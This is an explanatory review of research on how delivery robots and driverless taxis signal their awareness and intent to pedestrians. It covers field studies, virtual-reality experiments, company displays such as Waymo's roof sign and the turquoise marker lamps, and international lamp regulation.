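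Pedestrians also encounter robots differently from cars. A car and a pedestrian at a crossing settle who goes first and then part. A robot may approach the pedestrian, follow her or stop in front of her, with no kerb between them. People on foot manage such encounters with each other partly through eye contact and body language. According to *Robots Among Us*, an observational study of robots in shared spaces, these cues are useless with robots, so people are unsure how a robot will move next. Delivery robots never had drivers, so a signal on one cannot be a replacement for a driver. Robots also sometimes depend on pedestrians, for example to press the button at a crossing.

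Trust here means expecting the robot to keep out of the way, and acceptance means tolerating or helping it. Stepping aside is poor evidence of either. People may move over because they doubt the robot will steer around them, and may walk straight on if they trust it to.

### Who gives way on the pavement

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) reports a study of Starship delivery robots at work in Milton Keynes and Northampton. The researchers followed the robots and recorded about 12 hours of video over three days, and one of them spent another week observing robots in Tallinn. The robots were knee-high, weighed about 35 kg, and had an orange blinking flag, white front lights and red rear lights.

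Most people paid the robots little attention but still made room for them. Two people walking side by side fell into single file. A restaurant worker pulled a trolley inwards and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside. When the robot slowed instead of speeding up, he told it to hurry and gave it a small kick. Pelikan and colleagues describe people as "granting passage" to the robots, but caution that accommodating a robot does not imply accepting it.

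For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts where robots had been delivering for more than a year. When a person blocked the way, the robots sounded a car horn or played the polite request in the paper's title, an advice message. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside for them.

People in the British towns made way without being asked, so the voice may not be why people moved aside. Sound probably matters most where people have not noticed the robot. In the busier Seoul district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone, so they avoided knee-high robots only at the last moment. A tall flag is meant to make the robot easier to notice without sound. Neither study compared robots with and without a flag, light or voice, or counted how often people gave way.

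The robots' movement caused more trouble than any lack of politeness. In one of the British videos, a pedestrian walking behind a robot almost tripped over it when it braked for no visible reason. Pelikan and colleagues saw and experienced many such moments. *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* recorded people swerving or stopping to avoid robots on a university campus in Arizona. Weinberg and colleagues report that many of the encounters could easily have led to a collision, and that the problem was slightly worse for cyclists.

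### A screen with eyes in Pittsburgh

The city of Pittsburgh tested Kiwibot's delivery robots on public pavements from June to December 2021. Weinberg and colleagues watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by. Residents placed only nine orders, so the company sent the robots on 1,400 simulated deliveries, which looked like real ones to people on the street.

Each robot had a flag 1.22 metres tall and a screen on the front. The screen displayed eye-like shapes, hearts or a few words, including "AUTONOMOUS". Despite this status message, people wondered what the robot was for, who owned it and whether someone was controlling it, and they made up answers. One person said it carried pizza, and another had heard that it delivered mail for the post office. One painter warned another that the robots had cameras and were watching them. A code on top of the robot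 linked to the city's explanation, but the researchers never saw anyone scan it.

People responded more to the eyes. In interviews they said they liked the face, and children stopped to inspect the robots, talk to them and push them. The researchers suspect that the eyes encouraged the children's behaviour. The robots also blocked the pavement, because they stopped whenever children stood in front of them.

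In one interview, a woman in a wheelchair who had met a robot on a crossing said she liked "their little face on the front", but her trust came from how the robot moved. She rated its safety at 5 out of 5 because it stopped before reaching anything in its way and waited until the way was clear. Most pedestrians who met shuttles and cars on the street also based their trust on the vehicle's movement.

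That is one person's view, and the researchers met few people with disabilities. Members of a local disability task force worried about devices blocking the pavement. A robot that blocks a dropped kerb is a nuisance to most people but can stop a wheelchair user from going any further. Weinberg and colleagues note that this had happened in an earlier Pittsburgh pilot. Some people therefore risk much more than others when they trust a robot to keep clear.

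Some people attacked the robots despite their friendly faces. The city recorded 17 incidents during the pilot. Seven people kicked a robot, and three turned one over or threw it into a rubbish container. One robot also hit a seated café customer, although the researchers saw no collisions themselves. The pilot had no faceless robot for comparison, so it is unclear whether the eyes made attacks on the robots more or less common.

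### Displaying where the robot will go

Delivery robots can stop suddenly or turn without explanation, so a message showing their intent could be useful. In *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots*, Kannan, Lee and Min (2021) surveyed 152 people online, mostly from a university where robots already delivered food. Of the 125 who had used or seen a delivery robot, 98 agreed that its movements were ambiguous.

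Participants watched animations of a robot that moved forward, stopped or turned left in front of a pedestrian. For each movement, they compared eight signals, four on a screen and four using lights. They rated how clearly each signal conveyed the robot's intent on a scale from 1 to 7, then ranked the eight by preference. The table shows the results for six of the signals for a left turn. A preference score of 1 means everyone ranked the signal first, and 0 means everyone ranked it last.

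| Signal for a left turn | Clarity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arrow | 5.36 | 0.86 |
| Two lights, flashing | 5.74 | 0.66 |
| Two lights, sweeping | 5.58 | 0.65 |
| One light strip, sweeping | 4.02 | 0.48 |
| Animated picture of the robot | 3.86 | 0.39 |
| One light strip, flashing | 2.47 | 0.30 |

People found the designs they knew from road signs and car indicators clearest. They preferred the arrow, although they rated the paired lights slightly clearer.

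When the robot was moving forward, words were clearer than pictures, with average clarity scores of 5.80 and 4.74. But a robot that displayed "STOP" as it stopped confused people, who thought it was telling them to stop. Adding the word "ROBOT" made the message the preferred signal for stopping. On a pavement, people can easily mistake a one-word intent message for advice, because either they or the robot could be the one to stop or turn.

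Kannan and colleagues asked participants about clarity and preference, not trust, and showed the pedestrian in danger only as a cartoon. They put all their signals on the front of the robot, where the person who nearly tripped in Britain could not have seen them. Some participants asked for signals on several sides.

The best evidence on trust comes from a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people. In *Your Way Or My Way*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2023) displayed a robot's planned path on the ground in front of it. A second version also displayed the path the robot predicted the participant would take, which showed that the robot had detected them. Trust was significantly higher with the path displays than with no display. The predicted path also helped people understand the robot, because they could change direction and watch the display respond.

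*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) reports a similar result. Its 18 participants, tested in virtual reality, trusted an automated vehicle more and felt safer when it projected its path onto the ground. In a shared space, a projected path suits pedestrians better than a message that the vehicle is giving way, because they need to know which side to pass on as well as who goes first.

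Neither result shows that a path display would work on a pavement. *Your Way Or My Way* used augmented reality, which adds graphics to a person's view of the world. Outdoors, pedestrians would need special glasses or the robot would need a projector. Kannan and colleagues doubt that projection suits delivery robots, because daylight changes and objects get in the way. People who enjoy testing how the display reacts might also delay the robot, as the children in Pittsburgh did.

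### Does the way a robot asks for help matter?

*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) compared three kinds of request in virtual reality. The 24 participants met a robot that needed them to step aside, press a crossing button or push it free. These situations came from an earlier analysis of 177 TikTok videos of delivery robots.

The robot played a spoken request, such as "Please push me out of this spot", displayed a sad face, or projected a game onto the ground. The games were based on Tetris, Space Invaders and Pac-Man. In one, the participant freed the robot by pushing it forwards so that Pac-Man chased ghosts.

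The kind of request barely affected whether people helped. Each participant received nine requests, 216 in all, and people refused only seven: two spoken requests, three sad faces and two games. Five of the seven refusals came when the robot needed to be pushed free. Because 97 per cent of requests succeeded, no kind could do much better than another.

Opinions differed much more. Participants rated the spoken request as the clearest but the least polite, and 16 of the 24 called it rude or impolite even though it included "please". One worried that the robot might hurt them if they disobeyed. Participants said they were more willing to help when the robot used the game than when it spoke, mainly if it needed pushing. They also accepted the robot more when it used the game or the sad face than when it spoke.

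Trust followed a different pattern. Cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement of the robot's abilities, was higher with the game than with either of the other requests. It was lowest with the sad face, though not significantly lower than with speech. Several participants felt sorry for the sad robot but doubted its competence, and one compared it to a baby. A display can therefore make people kinder to a robot without making them trust it more. However, trusting a robot to do its job is different from trusting it not to bump into anyone.

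Politeness and novelty may matter more over time. Four participants said they might not help again if they heard the spoken request often, and one expected the games to lose their novelty too. Some were annoyed when the robot did not respond to their help. In a role-play workshop described in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), a person acting as a robot played a joyful tune after receiving help, and the helper said it made him feel he had done the right thing.

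Late in the Pittsburgh pilot, a robot that had fallen into a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman who was talking on her phone walked straight over, read the screen and freed the robot with her foot. The screen changed to "THANK YOU", and she took a photograph because she found it "so sweet". Weinberg and colleagues think the message prompted her to act, and that people could have taken a siren alone as a warning to stay away.

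But people in Pittsburgh also helped robots without being prompted by a message. One woman studied a robot with a trapped wheel for about a minute, then lifted the robot free and patted it. A construction worker raised a vacuum tube so a robot could pass underneath. Others ignored robots in trouble, including a man who posed his dog beside one for a picture. A few memorable episodes are not enough to establish how much difference the messages made.

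### What the street studies have not measured

In a more recent field study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a robot with a peephole through which passers-by could see a display of its uncertainty. People helped the robot 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had looked inside first. This doesn't prove that the display persuaded them, because someone curious enough to stop is more likely both to look and to help.

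The clearest evidence that a signal affects whether people help a robot comes from an earlier experiment with a remotely controlled robot, which Weinberg and colleagues summarise. Passers-by were more likely to help the robot when it was stuck if it played a spoken request and kept moving, as though trying to free itself. The movement may have contributed by making the problem obvious.

None of the street studies described here measured trust both with a robot's signal on and with it off. They recorded what people did and said around working robots. The gains in trust came from virtual reality studies, and the clarity ratings came from online animations. Cheon and Shin note that researchers do not control commercial robots. Researchers can therefore follow a robot down the street but cannot switch off its voice for comparison.

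A delivery company could easily test this by silencing the robot's voice on alternate days. Researchers would need to ask people whether they had expected the robot to keep clear of them, because a voice that makes more people step aside may only make them more obedient. To measure helping, they would also need a task in which the amount of help can vary from person to person. *A Matter of Height* (2025), a laboratory experiment on compliance with robots of different heights, offers one. After participants thought the experiment was over, a robot brought them a voluntary questionnaire of 300 questions, and the researchers counted how many each person agreed to answer.

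The time of day would also have to match. In Seoul, office workers going to lunch complained that the robots were in the way, while some of those returning from lunch patted them.

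## What do vehicles in commercial service show pedestrians, and has the effect been measured?

By November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, had put the figure at 250,000 in a May 2025 talk, released as the Institute of Design podcast *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025). Pedestrians in these cities can now encounter signalling vehicles in daily life.

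The table shows the main displays and sounds that Waymo, its competitor Zoox and Mercedes-Benz have described.

| Vehicle | Signal | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Roof display when the car has stopped at a stop sign | Awareness and advice |
| Waymo | Roof icon of a passenger getting in or out | A warning that a door may open |
| Zoox | Sound aimed at someone the vehicle will give way to | Intent |
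| Zoox | Coloured reflectors that distinguish front from rear | Direction of travel |
| Mercedes-Benz | Steady turquoise lamps | Status |

### Waymo's roof display

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, and the idea of signalling to pedestrians dates from those years. Google applied for a patent in 2013, with a priority date in 2012, and received it in 2015. *Pedestrian notifications* (2015) describes a car that detects someone about to cross, decides whether to stop or slow down, and gives an intent message announcing what it is doing or going to do. The car could use an electronic sign, lights, a loudspeaker or a physical signalling device.

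*AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (Axios, 2018) reported that Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, still had no special signals on its cars in late 2018. It also reported that by then Ford's test cars had a blinking screen above the windscreen and the start-up Drive.ai was testing vans in Dallas that displayed text.

Waymo introduced its roof display to help passengers find their car by a short code of their choice, usually their initials (Waymo, 2022). Powell recalled five identical Waymos waiting outside one department store. The company then added an icon of a passenger getting in or out, which Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) presents mainly as a warning to cyclists about opening doors.

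Waymo added messages for pedestrians in 2023. Maruccia's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes shifting grey and white rectangles, which meant that the car intended to give way, and a yellow pedestrian symbol, which meant that somebody was crossing. The yellow symbol was presumably for drivers, since the person crossing would already know this.

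Powell's talk explains why Waymo wanted a display. The company prefers to convey intent through "legible motion", an idea from robotics and animation. At a four-way stop, for example, the car edges forward to show that it is about to take its turn. But when Waymo asked pedestrians in San Francisco to rate their encounters with its cars, they were unsure what a car would do when it was stopping or had stopped. A stationary car has no motion to read, and people stood at the kerb wondering whether it had seen them.

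Waymo's cars show a forward-facing signal when they are already at a stop sign, but not at traffic lights. Powell, Waymo's head of design, gave the signal two meanings, "we see you" and "it's okay to cross". This may be the display with the shifting rectangles, which Maruccia reported as a message about the car's intent. If so, pedestrians who have seen neither explanation could reasonably take it as awareness, advice or intent. The abstract design may not help. The US Department of Transportation (2022) summarised research in which unfamiliar, unintuitive signals stayed unpopular even after researchers had explained them.

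An invitation like "It's okay to cross" also goes against the advice in the German design principles. But Waymo shows the message once the car has stopped, and pedestrians can see that it has, which guards against a false signal like the one in the Leeds simulator.

Pedestrians in *eHMI for All*, and apparently in the Munich experiment, also responded to a light on a car that had already stopped. These results make it plausible that Waymo's display reassures people or gets them moving, but neither experiment tested Waymo's design.

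### Zoox's lights and directed sound

Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Its vehicle has no human controls. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), the front and rear look identical, and the vehicle can drive in either direction without turning round.

Pedestrians can see which way an ordinary parked car is facing, so no experiment on external signals has had to supply that cue. A stationary Zoox, however, could set off in either direction. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* reports that the company has moved the reflectors on its newer version and made them change colour, so that people can tell the front from the rear more easily. The newer version also has two-way audio at the door, so a passenger can talk to someone outside.

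Zoox's more original idea is to aim sound at one person. Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021) reported that the vehicle had 32 speakers for this purpose. In slides for a workshop run by DVN (2023), a trade publisher on vehicle lighting, Zoox gave the example of a vehicle merging into a cycle lane and signalling that it would give way to cyclists or pedestrians. If only the intended person hears the message, nobody else can mistake it for theirs, as they could with any light or screen. Sound would also reach people who cannot see a display.

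The slides show what Zoox intended in 2023, which may differ from what people in Las Vegas hear now. The company's later brochure, Zoox (2025), mentions a more ordinary use of sound, identifying the vehicle to a waiting passenger.

### Turquoise lamps from Mercedes-Benz and in China

The turquoise Mercedes-Benz lamps, at the front and rear and in the wing mirrors, shine steadily to show only that the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) explains that turquoise is easy to distinguish from traffic lights, emergency lights and other vehicle lamps, and that it did better than other colours in tests with volunteers.

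Pedestrians have little opportunity to respond to the lamps, because hardly anyone crosses on foot the roads where the system, Drive Pilot, is used. According to Mercedes-Benz, it drives in the right-hand lane of the motorway in Germany at up to 95 km/h, and the California permit covers tests on freeways. Drive Pilot is conditionally automated, so a person sits behind the wheel ready to take over. The company nonetheless told the German parliament's lobby register that the lamps would make a vehicle's behaviour predictable for cyclists and pedestrians as well as drivers (Bundestag, *Erstellung einer neuen Regelung im Bereich Beleuchtung für automatisierte/autonom betriebene Fahrzeuge*, 2024). However, a pedestrian who knows that software is driving still does not know whether the car will stop.

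China has drafted a standard for the same kind of signal. In October 2023, German officials and carmakers showed a United Nations working group a car with turquoise lamps that followed both the American recommendations and the Chinese draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023). A draft standard for a status lamp does not show what robotaxis in Chinese cities display, or whether they also signal awareness or intent.

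### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study appears to have compared pedestrians' trust in a commercial robotaxi when its signal is on and when it is off. Waymo comes closest to having the data. Powell said the company reviews examples from the street to see how the signal affects people's behaviour and whether it needs adjusting. He gave no figures and said Waymo had by no means solved the problem.

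Company researchers have run controlled comparisons indoors. Block, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Motional, another robotaxi developer, had 19 people cross in front of a virtual car that either showed, in one of two ways, that it had detected them or gave no such signal. The study has the same strengths and weaknesses as the other simulator experiments, regardless of who funded it.

Mercedes-Benz has tested turquoise marker lamps on public roads in the United States and Germany. Betz, Bohn and colleagues (2025) report in *ADS Marker Lamps* that the lamps did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk to other road users in these field tests. The company's customer studies also brought positive feedback. The field tests help show whether the lamps do harm, but not whether they make anyone trust the car. The customer feedback is weak evidence about pedestrians, because it comes from people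 who might buy the car.

The largest reported gain in trust comes from South Korea, though not from a commercial service. A government-funded project there developed displays and road projections between 2021 and 2026 and included demonstrations on the road. Its results appear in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of documents on vehicle regulation:

- Trust in automated vehicles rose from 24.0 to 41.5 per cent.
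- The share who considered them safe rose from 21.6 to 37.3 per cent.
- Projected messages cut the time people took to decide to cross by 3.64 seconds.
- With a message that the vehicle was giving way, everyone decided to cross.

Trust rose by a substantial 17.5 percentage points, but most people still did not trust the vehicles afterwards. The published summary omits the sample size and what people experienced between the two measurements of trust. If they watched a demonstration of a vehicle that behaved well, some of the gain is due to how it drove. The last result is only partly reassuring, because people who all cross when a message appears might also cross when the message is wrong.

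Surveys of residents could reach many more people, but it would be hard to separate the display's effect from other influences. If people in San Francisco trusted driverless cars more than people in a city without them, the roof display would be only one possible reason. San Franciscans have also watched the cars stop for them many times, perhaps ridden in one, and read different local news. Comparing the same city before and after a display arrives is also difficult because the driving changes too. Powell said that Waymo's cars were very cautious when they first came to San Francisco and often waited too long, and that the company then worked on making them more assertive.

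News of crashes can affect trust among people who have never encountered the vehicle. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that one of its cars made contact with a young pedestrian in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and that the federal road safety agency told the company it intended to investigate. A month earlier, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked the company's new effort to build trust to several incidents in which its cars had killed pets. A survey taken in the same week as such news could find that trust had fallen even if the display was working perfectly.

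Some distrust of these cars may be undeserved. Waymo reports that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. If that is right, a signal that made wary residents more trusting could bring their trust closer to the cars' safety record. However, that record does not measure how often the roof display is correct.

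A fleet operator could separate these influences fairly easily. The roof display runs on software, so Waymo could turn off the stop-sign message in a random half of its cars and interview pedestrians who had just crossed in front of a car from either half. Both groups of pedestrians would live in the same city, read the same news and meet cars that drive in the same way. Detecting even a diluted gain would take about 190 people per group, a small number for a service of this size. The cars' sensors could also record how long people hesitated.

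In September 2026, King's College London announced a grant for independent research into public trust in automated vehicles as they approach their launch in Britain (*School for Government awarded grant to study public trust in automated vehicles*). Researchers there can still measure trust before most people have encountered such a vehicle.

### What the rules allow

Governments regulate vehicle lamps closely, and a new colour usually needs an exemption. California waived two sections of its vehicle code to let Mercedes-Benz test its turquoise lamps. California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) requires the company to own the cars and have an employee in the driver's seat, and allows the lamps to light up on the road only while the automated driving system is engaged. If the permit lapses, Mercedes-Benz must disable them. Nevada allows the lamps on production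 cars from the 2026 model year. Germany permits them for testing until July 2028.

The technical model for all of this is *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), which the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2019 and revised in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so it is binding only if a government or a permit refers to it.

Elsewhere, many countries follow vehicle regulations that governments negotiate through a United Nations forum, WP.29. In November 2022 the forum endorsed the recommendations summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling*. These are that automated vehicles should not have to carry signalling lamps beyond those on ordinary cars, but that there should be uniform rules for a status lamp in case individual countries want one. The forum also endorsed continued monitoring of research on signals and safety.

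Four years later those uniform rules are still a draft. A UN task force presented the first version to the forum's lighting group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wanted to finish it without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting the UN's road traffic forum. The lighting group asked for an official text at its next session. Under the current proposals, the lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them, so they could switch off when a car crosses a border.

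The draft covers status only. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status Report* shows that in April 2026 the task force was still asking whether the lamps might pulse. In September, a Japanese proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) called for a continuous light with no flashing. Of the pulsing and steady lights in Braunschweig, only the pulsing one helped pedestrians, so regulators are closest to agreeing on the message with weaker evidence that it helps pedestrians.

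Another UN group has proposed a principle of "prohibited if not allowed" that could also hinder intent displays, according to UNECE, the UN body that hosts these negotiations. A vehicle seeking approval under the main lighting regulation could not carry any device that the regulation does not mention, except warning lamps and new technologies that go through a special procedure. A roof display like Waymo's would probably need that procedure or a rule of its own.

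None of these lamp rules directly addresses inviting people to cross. Limits on such invitations come from sources with less legal force, such as the German principles and Britain's Highway Code, neither of which binds an American robotaxi company.

### Should a signal be compulsory?

Japan wants status lamps to promote social acceptance, make traffic management and enforcement easier, and help emergency vehicles pass smoothly. Enforcement is the most concrete reason, though it doesn't apply to a car with nobody in it. In California, the person behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz that is driving itself does not count as the driver and is exempt from several traffic rules, so police need a way to tell whether the person or the car is driving.

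France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association nevertheless want the lamps visible from all sides so that pedestrians can see them too, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp*. ADAC, the German motoring club, argues similarly in *Marker Lights for Automated Driving* that people could adapt to an automated vehicle if they recognised it. How much the lamps would help depends on how recognisable the vehicle already is. Design guidance sold by BSI, the British standards body, assumes that vehicles built only for automated driving will look distinctive. Pedestrians are unlikely to mistake a Zoox for an ordinary car, but a Mercedes-Benz S-Class looks the same whether a person or the automated system is driving.

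Despite Mercedes-Benz's lobbying, the international carmakers' association, OICA, told the lighting group in April 2026 that it did not seek a mandate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position paper on ADS marker lamps* lists OICA's objections: nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in the real world, and the lamps could attract vandals and cargo thieves, endanger children travelling alone, and give hackers something to spoof. The first objection fits the research on pedestrians, which has found little benefit from status messages alone. The concern about attacks is stronger for lorries and private cars than for robotaxis, which are already recognisable by their sensors.

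In 2023, the United Kingdom saw no benefit in the lamps and worried that the public might react to them unexpectedly, for instance by taking more risks in front of a car they knew to be automated. It suggested radio links between vehicles and with roadside equipment instead, but these would not help a pedestrian without a receiver.

In April 2026, the International Federation of Pedestrians and the European Cyclists' Federation objected to a different signal, a turn indicator that a vehicle projects onto the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They asked governments not to regulate for it until research showed that it reduced conflicts or crashes in real traffic. They also argued that people on foot often have priority already, and that such signals could shift the burden of avoiding a collision onto them. The same concern applies to a car that signals that a pedestrian may cross where she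 already has the right to.
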